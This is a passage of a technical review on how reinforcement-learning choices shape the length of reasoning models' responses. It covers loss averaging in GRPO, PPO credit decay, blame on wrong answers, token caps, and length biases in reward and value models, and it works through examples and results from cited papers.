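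The effect on accuracy was less clear. Huang and colleagues expect token-mean averaging to do better when lengths vary widely, and sequence-mean averaging to do better when wrong answers are much longer than correct ones. Qwen3-1.7B had the larger length gap between correct and wrong answers, and sequence-mean averaging finished ahead by 1.2 and 2.7 points on the two training sets. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose lengths varied more, token-mean averaging finished ahead by 1.2 points on one set and behind by 0.8 on the other. Balanced Aggregation had the highest final accuracy in three of the four comparisons. Most of these differences are small enough that repeated runs might change the order.

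### Length curves and conflicting advice

The length curves of Nohara and colleagues show that sequence-mean averaging let wrong answers grow much longer than correct ones in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B trained stably.

Average length varied from problem to problem by a similar amount in the two models, with a standard deviation of 45% of the mean for the base model and 50% for the R1-Distill model. The models differed in how much length varied among responses to the same problem, and only that variation matters for this bias, because GRPO compares responses to the same problem.

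Token-mean averaging did not stop the growth in response length. In a preliminary run with DAPO's loss, Qwen3-1.7B-Base's responses got longer throughout training while its validation scores stayed stable. Weighting all tokens equally removes one source of growth but leaves others, such as training that discourages the model from stopping after a wrong answer.

Practical advice on which averaging rule to use is conflicting. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, recommends switching to sequence-mean averaging if answers gradually get longer while accuracy stays flat. Verma argues that under token-mean averaging, a long wrong answer spreads its penalty thinly over many tokens. Dr. GRPO's developers, however, blame sequence-mean averaging for the same symptom.

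But that describes sequence-mean averaging. Under token-mean averaging, tokens in long and short wrong answers get the same penalty, as the table above shows. Verma is right that long responses have more total influence under token-mean averaging. If the long answers in a run are mostly correct, this could make answers longer, and the recommended switch might help. If wrong answers are longer, the switch would weaken the penalty on long failures. Verma gives no measurements to support the advice. A developer can tell which case applies by comparing the lengths of correct and wrong answers to the same problems.

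### Training repeatedly on the same responses

The number of updates per batch can matter as much as how the loss is averaged. Nohara and colleagues first used DAPO's default settings, which sample responses to 512 problems and train on 32 problems at a time, for 16 updates per batch. Qwen3-1.7B-Base's responses started getting shorter during training, and its scores on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 fell. The steady growth appeared when they kept the same loss but sampled 64 problems at a time and made one update per batch.

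Responses may have become shorter because training was going wrong. The software that generates responses and the software that trains the model compute token probabilities slightly differently, and this discrepancy grew substantially under the default settings. Still, length fell in one run and rose in the other even though both used the same reward and averaging rule.

In *ReSPO*, Chen and colleagues changed how much old responses count. They measure how far a response has drifted by $W$, its current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it. Small changes per token add up to a large drift in a long response, but GSPO's ratio doesn't show this because it averages over length. If every token becomes 0.1% less likely, GSPO's ratio is 0.999 at any length, but a 5,000-token response keeps only 0.7% of its original probability.

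ReSPO replaces the clipped ratio with a smooth weight for the whole response:

$$\phi_{\text{correct}}(W)=\frac{1+W}{2}\,e^{1-W},\qquad \phi_{\text{wrong}}(W)=\sqrt{W}\,e^{2(1-\sqrt{W})}$$

Both weights are 1 for a fresh response. As a correct response becomes less likely, its weight rises towards 1.36, so training keeps pushing its probability back up. A wrong response loses its weight if it has become very unlikely, because it needs no further penalty, or much more likely, because a few such responses could otherwise dominate the update.

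Chen and colleagues compared ReSPO with GRPO, GSPO and the related VESPO on two Qwen3 base models, using token-mean averaging. With 32 updates per batch, ReSPO's response length and training score rose above those of the other methods early in training. Over the first 512 updates, ReSPO kept more weight on correct responses that had become unlikely, and the average length of correct responses grew faster. By the end, the smaller model's training accuracy was 27.1% with ReSPO, 23.0% with VESPO and 19.7% with GRPO.

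This supports the idea that old data can keep long correct responses out of the update, and that restoring them makes responses lengthen faster. But ReSPO also changes the treatment of wrong responses, so the result doesn't isolate this effect. Length also doesn't account for the whole gain in accuracy. Chen and colleagues sorted the smaller model's responses into ten length ranges for each of three reuse settings, and ReSPO was the most accurate method in 24 of the 30 comparisons.

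### What "unbiased" promises

Developers have used a constant divisor to stop responses from getting longer and to stop them from getting shorter. Dr. GRPO uses it to discourage long wrong answers. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), which trains a model to identify many objects in an image, uses it to keep responses from shrinking. Early in training, shorter responses were more likely to have a positive advantage. Sequence-mean averaging gives each token of those responses extra weight, which pushes the model to list fewer objects.

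An update that is unbiased in Dr. GRPO's sense can still change length, and it doesn't give every response equal influence.

Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, discusses a July 2026 preprint by Ding, Zhang and colleagues on this conflict. They argue that, under certain assumptions about what the policy can represent, no method can keep the gradient unbiased and also give responses of every length equal influence.

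A simple version of the argument leaves out the baseline and multiplies each response's update by a weight $w(L)$ that depends only on its length $L$. If exactly one response earns a reward, the expected update is the correct gradient multiplied by that response's $w(L)$. This factor is the same whichever response earns the reward only if $w(L)$ is constant. But the total weight of a response's $L$ tokens is $L\,w(L)$, which is equal for all responses only if $w(L)$ is proportional to $1/L$. Both conditions hold only if all responses have the same length.

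*VL Norm*, by He and colleagues, describes its method as unbiased, but the method can have the same length bias as GRPO. At the setting that minimizes noise, its weights within a group are proportional to $1/L$, where $L$ is the response length, exactly as in GRPO. He and colleagues call the method unbiased because they treat every response's gradient as an equally valid estimate. That assumption fails if correct answers tend to be shorter or longer than wrong ones.

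Schwab works out when dividing by length makes the expected update lower the success rate. The analysis covers rewards of 0 or 1, with updates that compare each reward with the overall average. In this setting, the update can lower the success rate only if lengths vary among the correct responses or among the wrong ones. If all correct responses have one length and all wrong responses another, the update still increases the success rate.

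One of Schwab's examples has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Steps | Probability | Change per unit of step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 100 | 10% | +0.0003 |
| Short success | 1 | 10% | +0.0014 |
| Long success | 100 | 80% | −0.0017 |

Dividing by length gives the short success 100 times the weight of the long one. The model in the example assigns each outcome a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Reinforcing the short success raises its score and lowers the other scores in proportion to their current probabilities. The long success is the most common outcome, so its score falls the most, and some of its probability goes to failure. The average outcome gets shorter and success becomes less likely. In this example, the chance of success falls only if the long outcomes are more than about 33 times as long as the short one.

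If training could adjust the probability of each outcome independently, the success rate would not fall. Language models share parameters across all their responses, so their success rate could fall. The calculation also describes the average first step in a small artificial model, whereas actual training uses optimizers and many steps.

The biased update, which divides by length, may even do better over a longer run. Schwab simulated a branching task designed to produce the problem, starting from a success score of 85.5%. After 512 attempts, the score had fallen 0.4 points with division by length and risen 2.1 points without it. After 8,192 attempts, the score was 97.1% with division and 95.5% without it.

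## Blame for wrong answers and the role of problem difficulty

GRPO and its variants give every token in a response the same advantage, including the end token. This is called uniform credit. When an answer is wrong, the model is therefore also penalized for stopping where it did.

The end-token theorem in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* compares two policies that assign the same probability to every token of a sampled response except the last. If the advantage is negative, the policy that gives the end token a lower probability has the lower loss, until clipping takes effect. The paper concludes that a negative advantage is enough to encourage longer responses, so training on hard problems, where most answers are wrong, should make responses longer.

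### Stopping and continuing

The theorem is right about the last token, but the same reasoning applies to every other token in the response. At each earlier position the model continued instead of stopping, and penalizing that makes stopping there slightly more likely. In a wrong response of 1,000 tokens, the penalty applies to one stop and 999 continuations.

To see which effect is larger, suppose a model stops with probability 1/500 at every position, so its responses average 500 tokens. It computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. One unit of blame lowers the end token's score by 1 − 1/500 at the position where the model stopped, and raises it by 1/500 at each position where it continued. Over a response of $L$ tokens, the total change is

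$$-1+\frac{L}{500}$$

For a wrong answer of 200 tokens this is −0.6, so the model becomes less likely to stop. For a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens it is +1, so the model becomes more likely to stop. Blame therefore lengthens responses when the wrong answer is shorter than average and shortens them when it is longer. If every response were wrong and every token got the same blame, the two effects would cancel on average.

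*Cliff* reaches a similar result for GRPO by counting tokens. Each complete response has one end token and $L_i-1$ others. Adding the advantages of the other tokens and subtracting those of the end tokens gives

$$\sum_i\big[\hat{A}_i(L_i-1)-\hat{A}_i\big]=\sum_i\hat{A}_iL_i-2\sum_i\hat{A}_i=\sum_i\hat{A}_iL_i$$

The last step works because the advantages in a group add up to zero. If one response in eight is right, its end token gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, which add up to zero apart from rounding. The remaining sum is positive only if the correct responses are longer on average. *Cliff* does not present this argument as a reply to the end-token theorem, but the argument shows why the theorem can't determine whether a whole group's update makes responses longer or shorter.

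The cancellation can fail if the model can partly tell right answers from wrong ones, because it may then learn to stop more readily after a right answer and less readily after a wrong one. Failing attempts would then get longer, as in Setlur and colleagues' account of models that learn to check their work.

It also fails for responses that reach the token cap. These contain no end token, so blame falls only on decisions to continue, which pushes length down.

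### The PPO theorem

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* also has a theorem about PPO, which does not use uniform credit. With $\gamma=1$, PPO's advantage for the token at position $t$ is

$$\hat{A}_t=\sum_{l\ge0}\lambda^l\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

where $V$ is the value model's prediction and $r_t$ is zero until the final token. If the predictions hardly change during the response, every $\delta$ is close to zero except the last one, $R=r-V(s_{T-1})$, where $T$ is the response's length. The final token gets all of $R$, the one before it gets $\lambda R$, the one before that $\lambda^2R$, and so on. For a long response these add up to $R/(1-\lambda)$. Averaging over the $T$ tokens and reversing the sign gives the loss:

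$$L_{\text{avg}}\approx-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

Developers often set $\lambda$ to 0.95, which makes $1/(1-\lambda)$ equal to 20. If a wrong answer has a reward of −0.5 and the value model predicts zero, the average loss per token is 0.5 × 20/1,000 = 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000. For correct answers, the shorter response has the lower loss. The paper concludes that PPO favours long responses when the reward is negative and short ones when it is positive.

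To test this, the researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with PPO on four olympiad problems that it had failed to solve in many attempts. Every response received a reward of −0.5, and the context limit was 20,000 tokens. Responses got longer as the loss fell. The researchers call this direct evidence that minimizing the loss causes the growth.

The run shows that responses can lengthen even when there are no correct answers to reinforce. But the relation between loss and length is weak evidence about why they lengthen. Dividing by $T$ makes the loss smaller for longer responses, whatever made them longer. The loss also falls as the value model learns to predict −0.5, because $R$ then approaches zero.

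### What the loss value leaves out

A smaller loss on longer responses does not by itself make the model write longer ones. PPO computes the loss on responses the model has already written, so the update cannot change their lengths. The update changes token probabilities, and it makes future responses longer only if it treats some tokens differently from others. If every token of every response got an advantage of −0.5 and the loss used a fixed divisor, the loss would be positive, but the expected update would be zero, as in the stopping example.

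Dividing each response's loss by its length treats tokens unequally, and so does PPO with $\lambda=0.95$, which assigns most of the blame to the end of the response. With flat value predictions, the last 20 tokens get 64% of it and the last 60 get 95%. The same problem motivates *VAPO* (2025), a PPO-based method from ByteDance. For a token 100 tokens before the end, the reward's weight has fallen to about 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.006.

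This encourages longer answers when the model is wrong. Suppose the value model predicts zero throughout and the model is about to give a wrong answer. If it stops now, the decision to stop gets an advantage of −0.5. If it continues and stops with a wrong answer 100 tokens later, the decision to continue gets only about −0.003. Training therefore favours stopping later, and would do so even if the loss used a fixed divisor. For correct answers, the same effect favours stopping sooner.

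The theorem can therefore be right about the direction for a reason other than the stated one. This push depends on errors in the value model. On an unsolvable problem, an accurate value model would predict −0.5 from the start, and no token would get any blame. The paper's appendix argues that predictions settle between zero and the true reward because training also penalizes changes in the value model. In that case, some blame would remain.

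Repeating the run with $\lambda=1$ and a fixed divisor would remove both sources of unequal treatment, apart from errors in the value predictions.

### PPO runs that went the other way

Small errors in the value model can outweigh the effect the theorem describes. The full theorem includes an error term of up to $\varepsilon/(1-\lambda)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest change in the value model's prediction from one token to the next. For the 10,000-token wrong answer, a steady drift of 0.00005 per token could cancel the main term.

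In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which such errors seem to have determined how response length changed. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on past AIME problems and other hard mathematics, using $\lambda=0.95$ and a reward of 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. If most answers were wrong at the start, as seems likely on such problems, the theorem predicts longer responses. Instead, length collapsed as soon as training began, and accuracy on AIME fell.

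Yuan and colleagues trace the collapse to the value model, which they had initialized from a reward model, as is common. A reward model learns to score finished responses, so it tends to give unfinished ones low scores. This gave tokens near the start of a response larger advantages than later ones, which the researchers say favoured short responses.

They then trained the value model on responses from a fixed policy before starting reinforcement learning. The collapse disappeared, although the policy still used $\lambda=0.95$. With this change and $\lambda=1$ for training the value model, accuracy on AIME reached 41.9%, compared with 5.6% for plain PPO. With the same $\lambda$ and the same negative reward, length may therefore collapse or not, depending on the value model.

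Responses can also get longer when credit doesn't fade, as they did in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* with $\lambda=1$. The theorem predicts no advantage for long wrong answers in that setting, and *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* warns that $\lambda=1$ may favour short responses whether or not they are correct. Hu and colleagues also made only one policy update per batch, so responses from an older policy can't explain the growth, but their code divides by response length, which still could.

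*VAPO* proposes a setting between the two. It raises $\lambda$ as responses get longer:

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha T}$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. Substituting this into the theorem's formula gives a loss of about $-\alpha R$ at every length, so the supposed reward for long wrong answers disappears. *VAPO* also uses token-mean averaging and several other changes, so its overall results don't isolate the effect of this one.

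### Problems the model never solves

GRPO can't reproduce the growth on unsolvable problems in the same way, because every advantage is zero in a group with no correct answers.

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* trained the same model on four olympiad problems with GRPO, and the reward and policy loss stayed at zero. The model soon produced outputs of fewer than 80 tokens, although the plotted lengths are those of the shortest responses, not the average. The paper suggests that short responses incur a smaller divergence penalty, which was the only part of the loss that remained.

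That explanation is incomplete. The penalty is zero when the model is identical to its anchor, so the penalty alone would not move the model away. Something else must have moved it first, perhaps numerical noise, which some optimizers can amplify when the true gradient is close to zero.

Groups without a signal are common. Mu and colleagues sampled eight responses to each problem in two popular training sets. Only 46.9% of the problems in DeepScaleR-40K and 27.1% of those in OpenThought-114K produced both right and wrong answers. The rest were too easy or too hard, and would have contributed only the divergence penalty to a GRPO update.

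### How difficulty changes a problem's influence

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes how much each problem with mixed results counts. The table shows the advantages in groups of eight with and without this division. The total weight is the sum of the advantages' absolute values.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Right / wrong, with division | Right / wrong, without division | Total weight, with / without |
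|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.875 / −0.125 | 5.3 / 1.75 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.50 / −0.50 | 8.0 / 4.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.125 / −0.875 | 5.3 / 1.75 |

When only one of eight answers to a problem is correct, that answer gets seven times the weight of each wrong one, with or without division by the group's standard deviation. But the division raises the problem's total weight from 44% to 66% of that of a problem solved half the time. Problems solved seven times out of eight gain just as much, so the division raises the weight of both very hard and very easy problems relative to those of medium difficulty. The boost is larger in bigger groups. A single correct answer in a group of 64 has an advantage of 7.94.

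The effect on length follows from the sum in *Cliff*. If every token counts equally and a fraction $p$ of the responses is correct, a problem's push on length per response is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\big(\bar{L}_{\text{correct}}-\bar{L}_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

Without the division by the standard deviation, the first factor is $p(1-p)$. The division can't reverse the direction of a single problem's effect, but it can change which problems have the most influence.

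Suppose the model solves a hard problem once in eight attempts, and its correct answer is 1,000 tokens longer than the wrong ones. It solves another problem half the time, and its correct answers are 500 tokens shorter than the wrong ones. Without division by the standard deviation of the rewards, the two problems contribute +109 and −125 to the pressure on length, so training favors shorter answers overall. With the division, they contribute +331 and −250, so training favors longer answers.

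Dividing by the standard deviation would make answers grow only if long answers do better on hard problems than on medium ones. If correct answers are shorter than wrong ones at every level of difficulty, the division strengthens the push towards shorter answers. The effect also depends on when in training a problem is hard. As the model improves, a problem may go from one correct answer in eight to seven, and the division then gives extra weight to the one wrong answer left.

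### Learning only from right or only from wrong answers

Leaving one kind of answer out of training gives a more direct view of what blame does. When Mu and colleagues did this with GRPO, models trained only on wrong answers lost more accuracy under a tighter token limit, an indirect sign of longer responses. They repeated the comparison with Dr. GRPO to remove the length bias. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on AIME 2024:

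| Training | Accuracy, 32,768-token limit | Accuracy, 8,192-token limit | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.80% | 19.22% | 9.58 |
| GRPO, wrong answers only | 34.95% | 29.69% | 5.26 |
| GRPO, right answers only | 34.01% | 30.26% | 3.75 |
| Dr. GRPO, wrong answers only | 33.18% | 28.28% | 4.90 |
| Dr. GRPO, right answers only | 33.65% | 29.95% | 3.70 |

Under GRPO, the model trained on wrong answers lost 1.5 points more than the one trained on right answers. Under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by length, it lost 1.2 points more. Most of the difference remained without the division, which suggests that blame also affects length in other ways. But the differences are small, the measure is indirect, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

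The first row complicates the idea that blame makes models wordy. The model lost far fewer points after training on wrong answers alone than before any training, with the loss falling from 16.0 points to 3.9 for the 7-billion-parameter version. This training seems to have taught both models to finish within 8,192 tokens, which was also the cap during training. Blame for responses cut off at that cap would make responses shorter, as *Cliff* predicts.

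Blame also improved accuracy. In a longer experiment that raised the cap in three stages, the smaller model reached 40.2% on AIME 2024 without training on any correct answers, compared with 40.5% for ordinary GRPO. A model that can already solve many problems can apparently improve a great deal just by making its wrong answers less likely.

Training on wrong answers alone doesn't work for every model and task. *RL in Name Only?* also tried this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with its simpler fine-tuning method. Accuracy reached 76.0% on grade-school problems, close to GRPO's 78.2%, but was 0% on Countdown, where GRPO reached 71.4%.

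In the Countdown runs, correct responses grew slightly under GRPO, while wrong ones first got shorter and then much longer. Fine-tuning on both correct and wrong answers produced the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned on only correct answers, correct and wrong responses stayed about equally long. Part of the late growth may be due to problem difficulty, since the wrong answers that remained probably came from harder problems. But difficulty alone wouldn't explain why the model trained only on correct answers differed, unless its wrong answers came from a different mix of problems.

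Blame can also shorten answers by disrupting the policy. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) finds that under uniform credit and token-mean averaging, long wrong responses dominate the gradient. When the researchers also loosened the lower clipping limit, tokens at points where the model had several plausible continuations quickly lost probability. The model's choices became less varied and its responses shorter.

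### Is uniform credit the cause?

*RL in Name Only?* argues that uniform credit is the main reason responses get longer. It says that spreading a negative advantage over more tokens lowers the penalty on each one, and cites *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* in support. But the lower penalty comes from dividing by response length, not from uniform credit itself.

If uniform credit were the cause, replacing it should make responses shorter. *Cliff* tests this by having a second language model, the judge, find the first mistake in each wrong response. Tokens from the mistake onward get the usual blame, and tokens before it get almost none. *Cliff* applies this method to Qwen3-4B-Base after fine-tuning it on worked solutions. With the strongest of three judges, the trained model's responses were longer, averaging 1,506 tokens compared with 1,279 under GRPO, and its average accuracy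 on mathematics was 65.7% instead of 61.7%.

Responses got longer when credit became less uniform. This makes sense if decisions to continue normally offset the blame on the end token. When the judge spares the correct opening of a response, many decisions to continue escape blame, but the decision to stop still gets all of it. According to the analysis in *Cliff*, the method lengthens responses if

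$$\frac{\bar{L}_{\text{correct}}}{\bar{L}_{\text{wrong}}}>1-\bar{s}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average share of a wrong response that comes before the first mistake. In the training run that tracked this share, for another model, it settled at about one half. Correct answers then need to be only half as long as wrong ones for length to grow, whereas under GRPO they must be longer.

The researchers also tried rewarding the correct opening as strongly as a correct answer. Responses grew to 1,959 tokens and accuracy fell to 64.0%. The researchers suspect the model learned to extend the safe part of its reasoning before attempting the difficult steps.

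### Shorter answers from solvable problems

Based on its theorems, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* recommends building a model's ability by training it on hard problems first, and then shortening its answers by training it on problems it sometimes solves.

To check how difficulty affects length, the researchers first chose three sets of four AIME problems, which the model solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time on average before training. Under both PPO and GRPO, responses got shorter on all three sets as accuracy rose. If the number of wrong answers determined whether responses got longer or shorter, length should have grown on the hardest set, at least at first, because about five in six of the initial responses there were wrong. For GRPO, the decline fits the covariance explanation better, because this kind of model's correct answers tend to be much shorter than its wrong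 ones.

The second phase used PPO on just eight problems from the MATH training set. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B:

| Benchmark | Average tokens, before / after | Accuracy, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 4,842 / 1,965 | 84.2% / 81.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 12,104 / 6,752 | 32.5% / 30.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 7,847 / 2,936 | 70.6% / 69.4% |
| MMLU-STEM | 2,597 / 821 | 40.6% / 53.1% |

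Averaged over the four benchmarks, responses became 54% shorter and accuracy rose by 1.4 points. The 7-billion-parameter model's responses became 40% shorter, and its accuracy rose by half a point. Both models became slightly less accurate on all three mathematics benchmarks, so the improvement came entirely from MMLU-STEM. The researchers chose checkpoints with short responses and reasonable accuracy, so other checkpoints would show a different trade-off.

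This is good evidence that much of these models' reasoning was unnecessary for most of the problems they could solve, but weaker evidence for the theory behind the method. With $\lambda$ below 1, PPO does favour ending earlier after a correct answer, as the theorem predicts, but selecting for correct responses could also have shortened the responses by itself if the correct ones were already shorter. The reward contributed too, because a wrong boxed answer received −0.5 and a response without a boxed answer received −1, so running out of room before answering was penalised more than answering wrongly.

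The experiment also tests only half of the proposal. The paper counts the earlier training of existing reasoning models as the first phase, but the R1-Distill models learned to write long answers by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The initial length of their answers therefore doesn't show that blame on hard problems made them wordy.

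## Reward terms and token limits that move length

Developers often change response length on purpose, by adding a length term to the reward or by limiting how many tokens a response can have. Other rewards favour long or short responses by accident, because what they measure varies with length. Many current models also have adjustable effort levels, so the length of a released model's answers depends partly on a setting and is weak evidence of what training did.

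### Penalties for very long answers

*DAPO* (2025), which introduced the token-mean averaging discussed earlier, also penalizes overlong responses. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, compare this penalty with other length terms. For a response of length $L$, a limit $M$ and a buffer of $B$ tokens below the limit, the penalty is

$$S(L)=\begin{cases}0 & L\le M-B\\[2pt] \dfrac{M-B-L}{B} & M-B<L\le M\\[2pt] -1 & L>M\end{cases}$$

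With a limit of 20,000 tokens and a buffer of 4,000, responses of up to 16,000 tokens receive no length penalty. A response of 17,000 tokens loses 0.25 from its reward, and one of 19,000 loses 0.75.

Under GRPO, the size of the penalty can matter less than these numbers suggest. Suppose all eight responses to a problem are correct and one loses 0.25 for its length. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives that response an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38. The advantages would be the same if the penalty were 0.01, or if that response were wrong and the other seven were correct. DAPO avoids this case by skipping groups in which every response is correct.

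This penalty can only shorten responses, but other explicit reward terms can lengthen them. One term in the same comparison subtracts the distance between a response's length and a target, so it rewards responses below the target for getting longer.

A length penalty doesn't guarantee short answers either, since Phi-4-reasoning-plus's answers grew despite one. When Shrivastava and colleagues strengthened that penalty in early runs, it either barely changed answer length or reduced accuracy.

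### How a token cap turns correct reasoning into failure

A token cap can shorten responses without any length term in the reward, because the responses it cuts off count as wrong even if they would have reached the right answer. Suppose four responses to a problem would naturally end after 4,000, 6,000, 9,000 and 11,000 tokens, and only the shortest is wrong. The covariance of length and reward is +875, so a reward for correctness favours longer responses. With a cap of 8,000, the last two stop at 8,000 tokens and count as wrong. The only correct response now has 6,000 tokens, the wrong ones average 6,667, and the covariance is −125, so the same reward favours shorter responses.

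*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model with a cap of about 8,000 tokens per response. At first, the cap cut off roughly 40% of responses. Accuracy on the training problems rose over the first 100 steps, but accuracy among the responses that finished fell sharply. Most of the gain came from the model finishing more of its responses. Suppose 60% of responses finish and 70% of those are correct, which gives an overall accuracy of 42%. If 90% finish and only 60% of those are correct, overall accuracy rises to 54%.

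Excluding responses cut off at the token limit from the training update slowed the drop in response length, which is good evidence that penalizing those responses was causing the drop. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, this masking did not help later in training, when the limit had reached about 32,000 tokens, so the Skywork developers didn't adopt it.

How much a token cap lowers accuracy depends on how tight the cap is and how hard the problems are. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), training with a cap of 8,192 tokens improved token efficiency by 71%. A cap of 4,096 tokens cut off more than 45% of responses at first and over 10% after 200 steps, and accuracy on AIME fell by 9.7 points.

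Li, Lou and colleagues found a similar split between easier and harder tests when they gave no credit for correct answers longer than about 4,000 tokens. On MATH500, the easier test, the model trained with this limit scored 86.5% with an average of 1,438 tokens, compared with 87.2% and 5,788 tokens for ordinary GRPO. On AIME 2024, the limit lowered the score much more, from 41.0% to 32.5%.

A cap can also stop responses that would not have finished even with more tokens. When Nohara and colleagues doubled the limit, the share of responses cut off barely changed, so most of those that passed 32,000 tokens also passed 64,000.

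### Raising the cap in stages

Some developers start with a low cap and raise it during training, which roughly tests how strongly the cap limits length. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, the first stage capped responses at 8,000 tokens. The model compressed its reasoning and at first did worse than before training, then recovered after 1,000 to 2,000 steps. When the cap was raised to 16,000, length and accuracy rose, then levelled off within about 500 steps. Further increases to 24,000 and 32,000 had similar effects. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* reports that another project, DeepScaleR, also got better results each time it raised the cap, from 8,000 to 16,000 and then 24,000.

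The timing makes the cap the likely cause of these jumps, as it does for the late jump in R1-Zero. But part of each jump occurs because the higher cap cuts off fewer responses. If a fifth of the responses hit a cap of 8,000 tokens and would otherwise have run to 14,000, raising the cap to 16,000 adds 1,200 tokens to the average length without any new learning. In AceReason-Nemotron, some of the later growth may also have restored length that the first stage had removed. A control run that stayed at the lower cap would help separate these effects from new learning.

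Raising a token cap lets responses get longer, but something else determines where their length settles. The same survey reports that Light-R1's responses settled at about 9,000 tokens under a cap of 24,000, and DAPO's at about 5,000 under a cap of 16,000.

### Preference models and rubrics

Before reasoning models, developers mostly used reinforcement learning to make chatbots more helpful. The reward came from a reward model, a network trained on human judgments of which of two answers is better. Reward models often give higher scores to longer answers, and can do so simply because the answers are long. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues investigated this link between length and reward in *A Long Way to Go* (2023).

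Li, Lou and colleagues ran GRPO with both kinds of reward. They trained a Qwen3 chat model with a 2025 reward model and a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model with a verifier for mathematics:

| Reward and model | Benchmark | Average tokens, before / after | Score, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Qwen3-4B | Arena-Hard-Auto (chat) | 1,139 / 2,374 | 66.6 / 85.8 |
| Reward model, Qwen3-4B | AlpacaEval (chat) | 737 / 1,993 | 40.1 / 33.9 |
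| Verifier, R1-Distill-7B | AIME 2024 | 13,213 / 11,079 | 52.4 / 57.1 |
| Verifier, R1-Distill-7B | MATH500 | 3,994 / 5,006 | 92.1 / 92.1 |

With the reward model, answers more than doubled in length on both chat benchmarks, even though the score on one of them fell. With the verifier, answers got shorter on AIME and longer on MATH500. The models, tasks and starting lengths all differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Still, the growth under the reward model is what we would expect if length itself raised the reward.

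Rubrics can bring the problem back into reasoning training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer questions about sound recordings. They check the answer and have another model judge the reasoning against a list of criteria. A longer response has more chances to meet a criterion, so they expect this reward to encourage padding. To counter this, they add a term equal to $1-L/L_0$, where $L$ is the length of the reasoning and $L_0$ is a fixed reference length. An extra passage then raises the total reward only if the criteria it satisfies add more than its length subtracts.

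### Removing a length bias step by step

*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a reward's relation to length can steer training. The researchers froze the value model from a PPO run and used its prediction of success at the end of each response as the reward. The policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already undergone 700 steps of reinforcement learning.

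The value model separated right answers from wrong ones well, but it was biased against length. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones got lower scores (a correlation of −0.43). The researchers estimated how the score changed with length among correct responses and among wrong ones, averaged the two trends, and subtracted that average from the scores. This lowered the scores of the shortest responses by about 0.11 and raised those of the longest by about 0.13.

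They then trained four models that differed only in how much of this correction the reward included. The first column below gives the correction's strength, measured as how much it varied within a group divided by the score gap between correct and wrong responses.

| Strength of correction | Steps | Change in length | AIME 2026 accuracy, peak / final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8% / 17.1% |
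| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2% / 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4% / 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2% / 16.2% |

With no correction, responses got much shorter. Each increase in the correction made the final responses longer, and with the largest correction they grew by a third. The four runs shared a starting policy, value model, data order and token cap, so this is close to a dose-response experiment.

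The order matters more than the exact percentages, because each strength had only one run and the runs varied from 87 to 257 steps. By the end of the last run, 97% of responses were hitting the 5,120-token cap, so length had almost no room left to grow.

Applying the whole correction made responses longer instead of leaving their length unchanged. A single correction for correct and wrong responses can be too weak for one group and too strong for the other, which may explain this. After a similar correction in the same paper, longer responses still scored lower among the correct ones, but now scored higher among the wrong ones.

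The run whose responses lengthened most reached the highest peak accuracy, above the 25.0% of ordinary PPO with a verifier, but it finished below the 21.2% where all four runs started. By then the model was restating its answer an average of 68 times per response, up from about twice at the start. The correction changed both response length and what the model was learning, so neither the peak nor the decline can be attributed to length alone.

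Li, Li and colleagues stopped the drift by turning the corrected score into a yes-or-no reward: 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. Length then stayed within 13% of its starting value for 310 steps, although this version used an even stronger correction. Once a response passes the threshold, raising its score further by changing its length doesn't increase the reward. With a threshold but no correction, responses became 20% shorter in 100 steps, presumably because short ones passed more easily.

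A verifier also gives a yes-or-no reward, so this kind of drift shouldn't occur in RLVR unless length affects which answers the verifier accepts. In the same setup, response length stayed flat over 300 steps of PPO with an ordinary verifier, while the share of training problems solved rose from 52.2% to 55.8%. But more than a quarter of the responses hit the cap, which may have limited any growth.

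### Rewarding the probability of the right answer

Another accidental push comes from rewards that replace the verifier with the model's own probabilities. In Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, the model writes its reasoning $z$ for a question $p$, and the reward is the log probability it then gives to a reference answer $a^*$:

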